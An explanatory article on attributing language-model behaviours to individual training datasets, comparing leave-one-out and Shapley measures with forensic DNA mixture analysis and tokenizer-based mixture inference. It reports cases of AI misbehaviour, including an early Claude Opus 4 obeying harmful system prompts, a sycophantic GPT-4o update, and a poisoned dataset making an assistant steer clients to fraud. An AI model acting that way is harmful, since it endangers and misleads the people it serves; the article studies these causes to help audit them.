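# Attributing a model's behaviours to individual datasets within a training mixture

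## What does it mean to say that a dataset produced a behaviour?

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces what a model does back to the data it was trained on. Developers usually train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on many datasets, and anyone who finds a fault in the finished model may want to know which datasets to remove. Each dataset is a *source*, and the *mixture* is the full set of sources with the share of each. A *behaviour* is a tendency that an auditor can measure over many prompts, such as how often the model complies with dangerous requests. Forensic scientists have long faced a related problem when a stain from a crime scene contains DNA from several people, and some of their methods are relevant here.

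Suppose a company starts from a chat model that answers 2% of a set of harmful test requests and refuses the rest. The company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on datasets of customer-service conversations, school mathematics, computer code and general instructions with answers. The model now answers 20% of the same requests, and an auditor has to say which dataset caused the increase.

Searching the four datasets for harmful content may well turn up nothing, because data that looks harmless can also weaken a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of two models, though less than openly harmful data did. *DataShield* (2026) describes a way to rank the examples in ordinary instruction datasets by how far each one shifts a model's internal state towards compliance. If that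 ranking is right, a minority of the examples in a seemingly harmless dataset can cause much of the damage to safety.

A dataset can also contribute to a behaviour by being missing from the mixture. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025, describes early versions that obeyed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. When one such prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic's staff discovered that they had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They did not think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the behaviour took several different changes to the training.

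### Training happens in stages

Developers train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text with a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate good answers to prompts. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the model more likely to give the preferred kind. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones.

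Each training stage has its own mixture. Outsiders can rarely inspect these mixtures, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and then training on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow, each with its own data.

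The standard definition of a mixture covers one stage of training at a time. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture of *n* sources as a list of *n* non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each weight is the probability that a training example comes from that source. Because the total is fixed, lowering one weight means raising at least one other. Some developers change the weights during a stage, so a source has a weight at each moment but only an average weight over the whole stage.

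A behaviour that appears after the last stage of training may originate in an earlier one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared four models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after preference tuning on Dolci, the Olmo 3 data for the later stages. All four complied with harmful requests more often afterwards, which places the change at the preference-tuning stage, and the preference data contained examples in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. Preference tuning also strengthened a tendency to write fan fiction on questionable themes, even after the researchers filtered the matching examples out of the preference data. They then found a much larger cluster of such examples in the supervised fine-tuning data and argue, on this circumstantial evidence, that preference tuning amplified something the model had already learned.

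Effects can also pass from one training stage to another through the model's own outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. But mentions rose at nearly the same relative pace in answers without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found many examples with the same words in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training data, so the habit could reinforce itself. An auditor who looked only at GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data would find these examples but might miss that the reward had led to them.

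### Presence, share and effect

Whether a source was in the mixture, how much of the mixture it made up, and how much it changed the behaviour are three different questions. People easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A dataset's presence in the mixture can be strong evidence that it produced a behaviour when its content is distinctive. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional chicken company from experiments on deceptive behaviour that Anthropic had helped to publish. The pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts of those experiments, without the prompts that explained the fiction. Few other texts could have supplied the name. But Anthropic also ran small experiments on whether the transcripts had changed the model's behaviour more broadly, beyond these references, and judged this very unlikely.

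A dataset's share of the training data depends on the unit of counting and the stage of training. In the Olmo 3 mid-training mixture, a collection of question-and-answer cards made from Reddit posts supplies 5.9% of the tokens but about 43% of the documents. Dolmino Math, a collection of synthetic mathematics, makes up 10.7% of the mid-training tokens but less than 0.2% of all the tokens that go into the base model. Developers also sample from the available data, so a dataset's share of the original pool can differ from its share of the mixture. Selected web pages make up 60% of the pool from which Ettinger and colleagues drew the mid-training data, but 22.5% of the mixture itself. Below, share means the fraction of tokens within a named stage.

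A dataset's share of the mixture doesn't determine the size or direction of its effect. *DataRx* (2026) mixed varying amounts of safety data into fine-tuning on GSM8K and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. A larger proportion of examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made the models less safe, while a small number from Aegis, another such dataset, cut the success rate sharply. A proposed explanation is that the BeaverTails examples are noisier. An auditor who ranked the datasets by share or intended purpose would have misjudged their effects.

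### Effect compared with what?

A dataset's effect is the difference between the existing model and a hypothetical one trained differently, but there are several candidates for that hypothetical model.

Write $v(S)$ for the rate of the behaviour after training on a set of sources $S$, with everything else about the training held constant, and $N$ for the full set. The *leave-one-out effect* of source $i$ is

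$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

the rate with all sources minus the rate after retraining without $i$. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, use the same difference to set prices for data. They measure something desirable, so a positive number counts in the source's favour; where $v$ is the rate of a harmful behaviour, a positive number counts against it, and a negative one means that the source was holding the behaviour down.

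One can also measure the *effect of adding the source alone*, $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, where the empty set $\varnothing$ stands for the model before it is trained on any of the sources in question.

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, which uses it to divide the winnings of a team among its members. It averages the source's added effect over every order in which the sources could join the mixture:

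$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $S$ runs over every group of the other sources, including the empty one. The difference on the right is the change in the behaviour when $i$ joins that group. The fraction in front is the proportion of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. These orders are a device for averaging and have nothing to do with the order of the data in training. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) lists finding the sources responsible for undesirable behaviour as one use of the formula, alongside setting fair prices and rewarding contributors. The formula's main attraction is a property called efficiency, which means that the values of all the sources add up exactly to $v(N)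 - v(\varnothing)$, the whole change in the behaviour.

In the earlier example of the company whose model went from 2% to 20%, suppose that only two datasets, A and B, could have affected the result. At least two quite different explanations fit those figures.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Each added alone | Each left out | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 2% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 18 points | 0 points | 9 points |
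| Both sources are necessary | 2% | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0 points | 18 points | 9 points |

With two sources, both fractions in the formula equal one half. If either source alone is enough, A adds 18 percentage points when it comes first and nothing when it comes after B, so its Shapley value is ½ × 18 + ½ × 0 = 9. If both are necessary, A adds nothing when it comes first and 18 points when it comes second, so its value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 18 = 9. By symmetry, B also gets 9 in each case.

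If either dataset is enough to produce the behaviour, an auditor using leave-one-out effects retrains without A, still sees a rate of 20%, and clears A, then clears B in the same way. Each verdict is correct about removing that dataset alone, but removing both would have brought the rate back to 2%. If both datasets are necessary, removing either one brings the rate back to 2%, so the auditor attributes a total of 36 percentage points to the two datasets, although the rate rose by only 18. The supplier of A could also truthfully say that its dataset does no harm by itself.

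Shapley values avoid both problems, but they are identical in two situations that call for different remedies. Deleting A completely eliminates the behaviour in one and has no effect in the other. A Shapley value of 9 points is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict what will happen if someone removes the dataset.

The second pattern probably has a counterpart in practice. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and not all the changes were datasets, so the case illustrates how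 effects can combine but is weak evidence about dataset mixtures. The fan-fiction tendency that survived the filtering of one stage's data may be an instance of the first pattern.

So the phrase "the responsible dataset" has no single meaning until someone specifies the comparison. A company that wants to repair its model by deleting one source needs the leave-one-out effect. A company considering using A without B should look at the effect of A alone or, better, the effect of adding A to its own mixture. Shapley values suit disputes over how to divide a total among contributors.

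The auditor must still choose whether to train on less data after removing a source or to replace it with something else. Ettinger and colleagues replace it when they screen sources for mid-training. They compare training on five billion tokens of the candidate plus five billion of web text with training on ten billion tokens of web text, so they measure the effect of the candidate *in place of* more web text. The auditor must also decide how to treat the empty set. For preference data, it corresponds to the model before preference tuning, but for pretraining data it corresponds to an untrained network, whose compliance rate means very little. Two training runs that differ only in their seed (the number that fixes the random choices) produce slightly different models, so each $v(S)$ should be an average over runs.

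How the behaviour is measured matters at least as much. Tamine and colleagues stress that a Shapley value depends on the chosen measure and is not an intrinsic property of the data. For example, Bhalla and colleagues' models refused harmful requests more often before preference tuning, but they also refused more harmless ones. The preference data therefore appears to weaken the model's safeguards if we count only harmful requests, and to improve the model if we count only needless refusals.

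### What an auditor can reach

Auditors usually describe their access in terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means seeing only outputs, white-box access means seeing inside the system, and grey-box access lies in between. Writers disagree about whether white-box access includes the training data. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), it covers the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the model's internal activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model, while training data and documentation count as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise notes that white-box access typically leaves out the data. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes the data in white-box access, and lists training data attribution only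 there. It adds that auditors often have partial access in practice, such as weights without training data. Listing what the auditor actually holds is therefore safer than relying on these terms.

| The auditor holds | Was the source present? | What was its share? | What was its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Sometimes, if its content is distinctive | Indirect inference at best | The behaviour's size, but not its cause |
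| Outputs and weights | Statistical tests on particular texts | Indirect inference at best | What a dataset does when added to the finished model |
| Training data and its records | Yes, if the records are right | Yes, if the records are right | Estimates only, and those usually need the weights too |
| Data, training recipe and the means to retrain | Yes | Yes | Yes, by direct comparison |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. A poisoned fine-tuning dataset is one of several possible causes. The firm has the logs and prompts but cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator sees only outputs and must experiment on a substitute model, so its conclusions are weaker. Only the company that built the model can check the fine-tuning data.

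An auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data can fine-tune the finished model on a suspect dataset and see whether the behaviour grows. This measures the effect of adding the dataset to a model that may already have been trained on it. If either of two datasets is enough to produce the behaviour, further training on one of them may change nothing, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that it played no part. Access to the data also has limits, since records can mislead even the people who keep them. Anthropic had full access to its own mixture and still learned of the missing dataset only after the model misbehaved.

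Retraining is the most direct way to measure a dataset's effect, but its cost depends heavily on the stage. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days and the later stages about nine. An auditor who leaves out one preference dataset repeats only the end of that schedule, but leaving out a pretraining source means repeating nearly all of it, once per source and more than once if chance variation matters. Exact Shapley values are infeasible at this scale because they require a model for every non-empty combination of sources, $2^n - 1$ in all. For the 24 sources in the Olmo 3 mid-training mixture, that would be almost 16.8 million training runs.

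## How do forensic scientists separate a mixed DNA sample?

A standard forensic DNA test examines around twenty *short tandem repeats*, which are places in the genome where a short sequence repeats several times in a row. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each version is an *allele*, named after its number of repeats. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent at each place, and the pair is their *genotype* there. Someone who inherited 12 repeats from one parent and 14 from the other has the genotype 12,14, while someone who inherited 16 from both has 16,16.

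*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how a laboratory reads these alleles. Staff extract the DNA from a stain, make millions of copies of the chosen locations (amplification) and sort the copies by length. The result is an *electropherogram*, a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height is roughly proportional to the amount of that allele in the sample. One person's DNA normally gives one or two peaks at each location.

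Amplification also produces errors such as *stutter*, a small false peak that usually sits one repeat away from the real allele. In a mixture, a stutter peak can look exactly like a real allele from someone who left very little DNA.

### Why a mixture is ambiguous

Suppose two people left DNA in a stain, and the chart of the sample has peaks for alleles 12, 14 and 16 at one location. The chart doesn't show which alleles came from the same person. One person could be 12,12 and the other 14,16, or one could be 12,14 and the other 14,16. In all, six pairs of genotypes could account for the three peaks. If the scientist knows that one person is the victim, with genotype 12,14, the other must be 16,16, 12,16 or 14,16. Peak heights can narrow this down further, since people who left more DNA generally produce taller peaks, but heights also vary by chance.

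Laboratory staff can sometimes separate the cells in a mixed sample by person before extracting the DNA. Once the DNA is extracted, no laboratory process can sort it by person. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (Zhu, Mao and Zhang, 2026) cites a comparison on sexual assault samples in which a device for isolating single cells gave a one-person profile from sperm in 96% of samples, compared with 32% for the conventional method. Those samples were well preserved, and old or degraded stains would do worse.

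Most mixtures therefore require statistical inference. Police without a suspect want each contributor's most probable genotypes so that they can search a database, while police with a suspect want to know how strongly the stain implicates that person. Zhu and colleagues stress that these are different mathematical problems with different measures of success. An auditor of a training mixture likewise chooses between searching all the datasets for the source of a behaviour and testing one that already looks suspicious.

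### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

When there is a suspect, the scientist compares two propositions, usually one from the prosecution and a reasonable alternative. In the example, $H_1$ could be that the victim and the suspect contributed to the stain, and $H_2$ that the victim and an unknown, unrelated person did. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, set out the calculation that modern software performs for each proposition:

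1. List every set of genotypes that the contributors could have. Each set, $S_j$, assigns one genotype to each contributor.
2. For each set, calculate how probable the observed peaks would be if those were the true genotypes. This probability is the set's weight, $w_j$.
3. Multiply the weight by the probability of that set of genotypes under the proposition. If the proposition names a person, any set without that person's genotype has probability zero. For unknown people, the probability depends on how common the genotypes are in the population.
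4. Add up the results.

The total is the probability of the observed peaks, $O$, under that proposition. The *likelihood ratio* is the total for one proposition divided by the total for the other:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(O \mid H_1)}{\Pr(O \mid H_2)} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \Pr(S_j \mid H_1)}{\sum_j w_j \Pr(S_j \mid H_2)}$$

A ratio above 1 supports $H_1$ over $H_2$, a ratio below 1 supports $H_2$ over $H_1$, and a ratio of 1 means the peaks favour neither. Both propositions assume two contributors, but in casework the scientist has to estimate that number too. A similar problem arises in training.

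Suppose that at one location the suspect is 16,16, alleles 12, 14 and 16 have population frequencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and every allele in the stain shows up on the chart. Under $H_1$, the victim's 12,14 and the suspect's 16,16 account for exactly the three peaks, so the probability of seeing those peaks is 1.

Under $H_2$, the unknown person must have at least one copy of 16 and no allele other than 12, 14 or 16. The probability of 16,16 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A genotype with two different alleles can arise in two ways, since either allele can come from either parent, so 12,16 has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 14,16 has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04. The total is 0.07, and the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14. The peaks are about 14 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if an unknown person did.

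A ratio of 14 is weak evidence, but the test covers many locations. If the alleles at different locations are independent, the scientist can multiply the ratios, so twenty locations like this one would give a combined ratio of about 10²³. According to *Bayesian Forensic DNA Mixture Deconvolution Using a Novel String Similarity Measure* (Petty, Hannig and Iyer, 2025), the FBI chose its 20 core locations so that their alleles would be independent.

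An older statistic, the combined probability of inclusion, is the proportion of the population that a scientist could not rule out as contributors. At this location, it covers everyone whose two alleles are both among 12, 14 and 16, which is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.16, or 16% of people. That figure includes people who are 12,14 like the victim and could not have supplied the 16. In *Evaluation of forensic DNA mixture evidence* (2016), Bieber, Buckleton and colleagues found that this was the most common method in much of the world at the time. They published a protocol for using it correctly but recommended that laboratories move to likelihood ratios.

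### What the ratio means

A likelihood ratio of 14 does not mean that the odds are 14 to 1 that the suspect contributed. Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, explain the difference with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before the evidence} \times LR$$

If the other evidence in the case put the odds at 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 14 would raise them to 14 to 1,000, a probability of about 1.4%. The prosecutor's fallacy, or transposing the conditional, is mistaking the probability of the evidence given a proposition for the probability of the proposition given the evidence. Hicks and colleagues note that defence lawyers, judges and journalists commit it too. They think the scientist should supply the likelihood ratio and leave the odds to the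 court.

The likelihood ratio also depends on who the alternative contributor is. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example with two contributors and two locations. The ratio was 2,895 when the alternative was an unrelated person, but 8 when it was the suspect's untested brother. Brothers share many alleles, so the same peaks distinguish them much less well.

### Three ways to set the weights

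Programs differ mainly in how they calculate the weights. *Binary* models give a set of genotypes a weight of 1 if it can explain the peaks and 0 if it can't, as in the worked example. They can apply rough rules about peak heights, but they can't allow for a missing allele. If the suspect were 16,18 and the 18 had not appeared, a binary model would exclude the suspect.

*Semi-continuous* models, such as LRmix, avoid this by assigning probabilities to drop-out (a real allele fails to appear) and drop-in (a stray allele appears), but they make little use of peak heights. *Continuous* models, such as STRmix, EuroForMix and TrueAllele, also calculate how well each set of genotypes explains the peak heights.

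Peak heights help because when two people share an allele, their contributions add up in one peak. If the second person is 12,16, both people have a 12, so the 12 peak should be taller than the 14 peak by roughly the height of the 16 peak. If the second person is 16,16, the 12 and 14 peaks should be about equal. The following table repeats the worked example with invented weights for two patterns of peak heights.

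| Second person's genotype | Frequency | Binary weight | Weight if the 12 and 14 peaks are equal | Weight if the 12 peak is taller by the height of the 16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,16 (the suspect's) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 12,16 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 14,16 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| **Likelihood ratio** | | **14** | **63** | **0.5** |

If the peaks are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.1), or about 63. If the peak for allele 12 is tall, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.001), or about 0.5, so the evidence slightly favours an unknown person over the suspect. A binary model, which records only which alleles are present, would give about 14 in both cases.

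Real weights are harder to calculate because nobody knows how much DNA each person left or how far it has degraded. STRmix deals with this by trial and error (Gill et al.). It begins with random genotypes and a starting value for each unknown quantity. At each step, it changes the genotypes at one location, shifts the other values slightly, works out what peaks to expect and compares them with the observed peaks. It then keeps or rejects the change using a rule that favours better fits. After discarding the early steps, the program weights each set of genotypes by the fraction of the remaining steps it spent on that set.

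EuroForMix instead searches for the amounts of DNA and other values that make the observed peaks most probable. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* describes how TrueAllele generates possible patterns of peaks and assesses how well each explains all the peak-height data. All three programs rely on the same basic genetics and chemistry, but different programs and laboratories can give different results for the same sample.

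### Whose DNA it is and how it got there

Even a very large ratio only concerns whose DNA is in the stain. Forensic scientists arrange the questions in a case into a *hierarchy of propositions*. The *sub-source level* concerns whose DNA it is, and the *source level* concerns whose blood, semen or other body fluid it is ("source" is a forensic term here and does not refer to datasets). The *activity level* concerns what someone did to leave the DNA there. The *offence level* concerns guilt, which only the court can decide.

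The murder of four University of Idaho students in November 2022 shows how different these levels can be. Investigators found DNA on the snap of a knife sheath at the scene, and the likelihood ratio for it coming from Bryan Kohberger rather than an unrelated person was about 10²⁷. Kohberger pleaded guilty in 2025. In *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, Alviar, Wickenheiser and Hall (2026) used the case to study how such DNA might get onto a sheath. In some trials, a stand-in for the suspect pressed the snap, while in others the stand-in shook hands with a second person, who then pressed it. They ran the trials with real hands and with artificial ones carrying a known amount of DNA.

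They estimated the probability of finding a profile from the suspect alone at 0.50 after direct contact and 0.067 after the handshake, giving a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 in favour of direct contact. Both probabilities are rough. None of the ten handshake profiles in either set of trials came from the suspect alone, and the 0.067 comes from an imaginary observation they added to every category to avoid a probability of zero. For direct contact, their table includes only three such profiles, although they report that all ten showed only the suspect's alleles. Counting all ten would raise the ratio to 11. Either ratio is far weaker evidence about how the DNA got there than the 10²⁷ is about whose it was.

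Gill and colleagues warn that people may apply a likelihood ratio calculated for one level of proposition to another, which can lead to miscarriages of justice. The difference between levels sometimes hardly matters. *The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions* discusses a large, fresh bloodstain at a burglar's point of entry, where there is little left to explain if the blood belongs to a suspect who denies ever having been in the building.

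For an auditor, asking whether a dataset was in the mixture is like asking whose DNA is in a sample, and asking whether the dataset produced the behaviour is like asking what that person did. For example, Claude's references to "Jones Foods" pointed to particular transcripts in the training data but did not show that those transcripts had changed its behaviour more broadly.

### Comparing a stain with a trained model

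Several parts of the forensic model have a plausible counterpart in training.

| DNA mixture | Training mixture | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Source | The developer often has a list of sources; the police rarely have a list of everyone who touched an object |
| Amount of DNA from a contributor | Share | More DNA generally means taller peaks, but a larger share can have a smaller effect or the opposite one |
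| Peaks | Measured behaviours | Laboratories choose locations that are independent; behaviours often overlap |
| Chance variation in amplification | Seed | Repeating an amplification is far cheaper than repeating a training run |
| Genotype | None | |
| Table of allele frequencies | None | |

Much of the strength of DNA evidence comes from multiplying likelihood ratios across separate locations in the genome. Two tests of harmful compliance, however, may largely measure the same tendency, so an auditor who multiplied their likelihood ratios could count much of the evidence twice.

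The lack of a genotype is more serious. A person's DNA is practically the same in every cell and at every age, so the laboratory can compare a fresh sample from a suspect with an old stain. The number of possible genotypes is also limited to 55 for a location with 10 known alleles and 210 for one with 20, so a program can consider them all. A dataset has no fixed set of behaviours that it passes on to every model. Its effect depends on the starting model, the stage of training and the other sources. An auditor can train a model on the suspect dataset alone as a rough reference sample, but the result may differ from the dataset's effect in the original mixture.

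Dataset attribution also lacks population tables. The 0.07 in the worked example came from known allele frequencies in people. Nobody has a comparable table showing how often a randomly chosen dataset would make a model comply with harmful requests, or even an agreed definition of the population of datasets to sample from. Without these, it is hard to know what to put in the denominator of a dataset's likelihood ratio.

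The third missing element is that contributions add together. In the forensic models, if two people both have allele 16, the height of the 16 peak is roughly the sum of their contributions. Butler and colleagues cite work in which the apparent proportions of a mixture at one location differed by as much as 35% from the estimate for the whole profile, but the approximation is still close enough for the software to predict the peaks from any proposed combination of people.

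The effects of training datasets don't have to add up in this way. In the earlier example, either of two datasets was enough to raise harmful compliance from 2% to 20%, and the rate with both was still 20%. If their effects had added as peak heights do, the rate would have been 38%. A dataset can also suppress a behaviour that another one encourages, whereas in the forensic models each contributor can only add to a peak.

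Two people's DNA makes the same mixture whichever sample goes into the tube first, but a trained model can depend on the order of its data. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, which starts at 0. Training on dataset A moves the number halfway to 1, and training on dataset B moves it halfway to 0. If A comes first, the number goes to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If B comes first, it stays at 0 and then rises to 0.5. The effects also aren't additive, since A alone adds 0.5 and B alone adds nothing, but A followed by B adds only 0.25. Real models have billions of such numbers, and each training step starts from wherever the previous one ended. Developers often shuffle the data within a stage, which reduces the influence of any particular order, but the stages still follow one another.

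Because of these differences, an auditor can't simply feed a model's behaviours into software like STRmix. But the auditor can still use the same basic approach of stating at least two explanations and working out how probable the observations would be under each, allowing for chance.

Zhu and colleagues describe another method, in which laboratories collect a few cells at a time and profile each small group separately. In laboratory mixtures with 50 times as much DNA from one person as from the other, this raised the likelihood ratio for the smaller contributor from between 10 and 100 to about 10¹¹. Auditors with access to the datasets can similarly train separate models on small groups of sources, although the sources may affect a model differently when they are all combined.

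## Can the number of sources and their shares be recovered from the finished model?

An auditor who has a finished model but no training records may want to know how many sources it was trained on and the share of each. Researchers mostly skip the count and estimate shares for a fixed list of candidates. Forensic scientists face a similar problem with DNA stains. They usually have to decide how many people contributed to a stain before calculating a likelihood ratio, and they have studied how much a wrong count matters.

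### Counting contributors

The traditional forensic method is the *maximum allele count*. Nearly everyone has at most two different alleles at a location, so the scientist finds the location with the most alleles, halves that number and rounds up. Five alleles, for example, indicate at least three people.

The answer is only a lower bound because people share alleles. If three people have the genotypes 12,14, 14,16 and 12,16, the chart shows three alleles, which two people could have supplied. The problem grows quickly with the number of people. *Estimating the number of contributors to two-, three-, and four-person mixtures* (Perez, Mitchell and colleagues, 2011) cites an analysis of 13 locations in which about 3% of three-person mixtures would look like two-person ones, while about 76% of four-person mixtures would look as if they came from two or three people. A scientist who mistakes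 a stutter peak for an allele may also count an extra person.

Counting the different alleles across all locations uses more of the data. Perez and colleagues calculated the alleles expected from various combinations of their 85 donors. Two-person mixtures had 37 to 51 different alleles, three-person mixtures 47 to 66 and four-person mixtures 57 to 75, so a sample with 50 alleles could come from two people or three. They also cite a statistical method that picks the number of people under which the observed alleles are most probable. In tests, it was right more than 90% of the time for two- and three-person mixtures and 64% to 79% of the time for larger ones. Those tests left out the random loss of alleles that is common in faint samples.

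*The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems* (Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the assumed number of contributors affects the likelihood ratio in real cases. The study used 152 pairs of samples from a Portuguese police laboratory, each made up of a mixture and one person's profile. An expert had estimated two contributors for 75 of the mixtures and three for the other 77. The researchers calculated every ratio with the expert's number and with one person more, and for the three-person mixtures also with one person fewer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the ratio rose or fell by a factor of more than 10,000.

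| Change in the assumed number | LRmix Studio | EuroForMix | STRmix |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two to three | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| From three to four | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| From three to two | 5% | 9% | 1%, with no comparison possible in 87% |

Adding an extra person changed 97% of EuroForMix's ratios by less than a factor of ten. Removing a person could have a much larger effect, and in one case it reduced EuroForMix's ratio from about 5 × 10²¹ to about 6, which made nearly conclusive evidence almost worthless. In most cases STRmix could not fit two people to the peaks and returned an error message or a ratio of zero.

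These figures measure sensitivity, not accuracy, because the true number of contributors to a casework sample is unknown. Costa and colleagues also ran each program once per setting, and STRmix's search is random, so some of its large changes may come from a search that had not converged.

Tests on DNA mixtures of known composition show that assuming the wrong number of contributors can produce a wrong answer. Gill and colleagues describe an exercise in which many analysts interpreted the same sample with STRmix. Nine of the 173 responses excluded a true contributor, in each case because the analyst had assumed one person too few. They report that assuming too few people tends to make the analysis miss the person who left the least DNA, while assuming too many tends to produce weak support for people who left none. The likelihood ratios for people who left a lot of DNA are much more stable.

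The scientist can also avoid choosing a single number. Gill and colleagues present a result by Slooten and Caliebe, who showed that under a few reasonable assumptions the overall ratio is a weighted average:

$$LR = \sum_i w_i \, LR_i$$

Here $LR_i$ is the likelihood ratio if there were $i$ contributors, and $w_i$ is the probability of $i$ contributors, given the DNA profiles and assuming the suspect was not one of them. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 with three contributors and 100,000 with four, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The overall ratio is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 100,000 = 20,800. Recent versions of STRmix can allow for uncertainty in the number of contributors, although in 2021 its developers had validated this only for two consecutive values, such as three or four. Most other programs still required the user to enter one number.

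### Why datasets are harder to count

The number of sources in a training mixture depends partly on how someone chooses to divide the data, whereas the number of people whose DNA is in a stain is fixed, even when nobody can establish it. C4, a widely used dataset of web pages, is a filtered selection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Meta listed the two as separate sources for its first LLaMA models, but someone else could reasonably count them as a single source of web text. A collection of computer code could likewise count as one source or as 87, one for each programming language, without any change to the data or the model.

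The maximum allele count also has no counterpart for datasets. It works because one person can supply only two alleles at each location, so a third allele proves that the DNA came from more than one person. A single dataset can contain any number of topics, styles and languages, so variety in a model's behaviour doesn't prove that it had more than one source.

Researchers start from a list of candidate sources, or of broader categories called *domains* (such as books or code), and estimate the share of each. Most of these methods assume that the list is complete. They require the estimated shares to add up to 100%, so they cannot account for a source missing from the list.

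### Clues in the tokenizer

Developers often publish a model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, even when they keep the model itself private. Customers use it to estimate what a query will cost. The tokenizer is a product of the training data, and *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use it to recover each source's share of that data.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Starting from single bytes, this procedure finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges them into a new token and repeats. The finished tokenizer contains the list of merges in order. Each merge implies that no other pair was more common in the whole sample at that step.

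Suppose the sample contained only English and Python code. At some step, pair X occurs 10 times per thousand bytes of English and twice per thousand bytes of Python, while pair Y occurs 4 times in English and 12 times in Python. If the next merge on the list is Y, then Y was at least as common as X overall. Writing $a$ for the share of English,

$$4a + 12(1-a) \ge 10a + 2(1-a),$$

which means that $a$ is at most 0.625. English therefore made up no more than 62.5% of the sample. Other merges set other limits, and Hayase and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that come closest to satisfying all of them.

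On tokenizers trained on known mixtures, the method's typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and about 1.3 points for five kinds of mostly English text, compared with about 20 points for random guesses. The researchers estimate that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's was in languages other than English.

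But these are shares of the text used to build the tokenizer, which may be quite different from the model's own training data. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's, so most of that list reflects OpenAI's choice of text, not Meta's. A tokenizer also helps little in investigating a fine-tuning dataset, since developers normally fix the tokenizer before pretraining begins.

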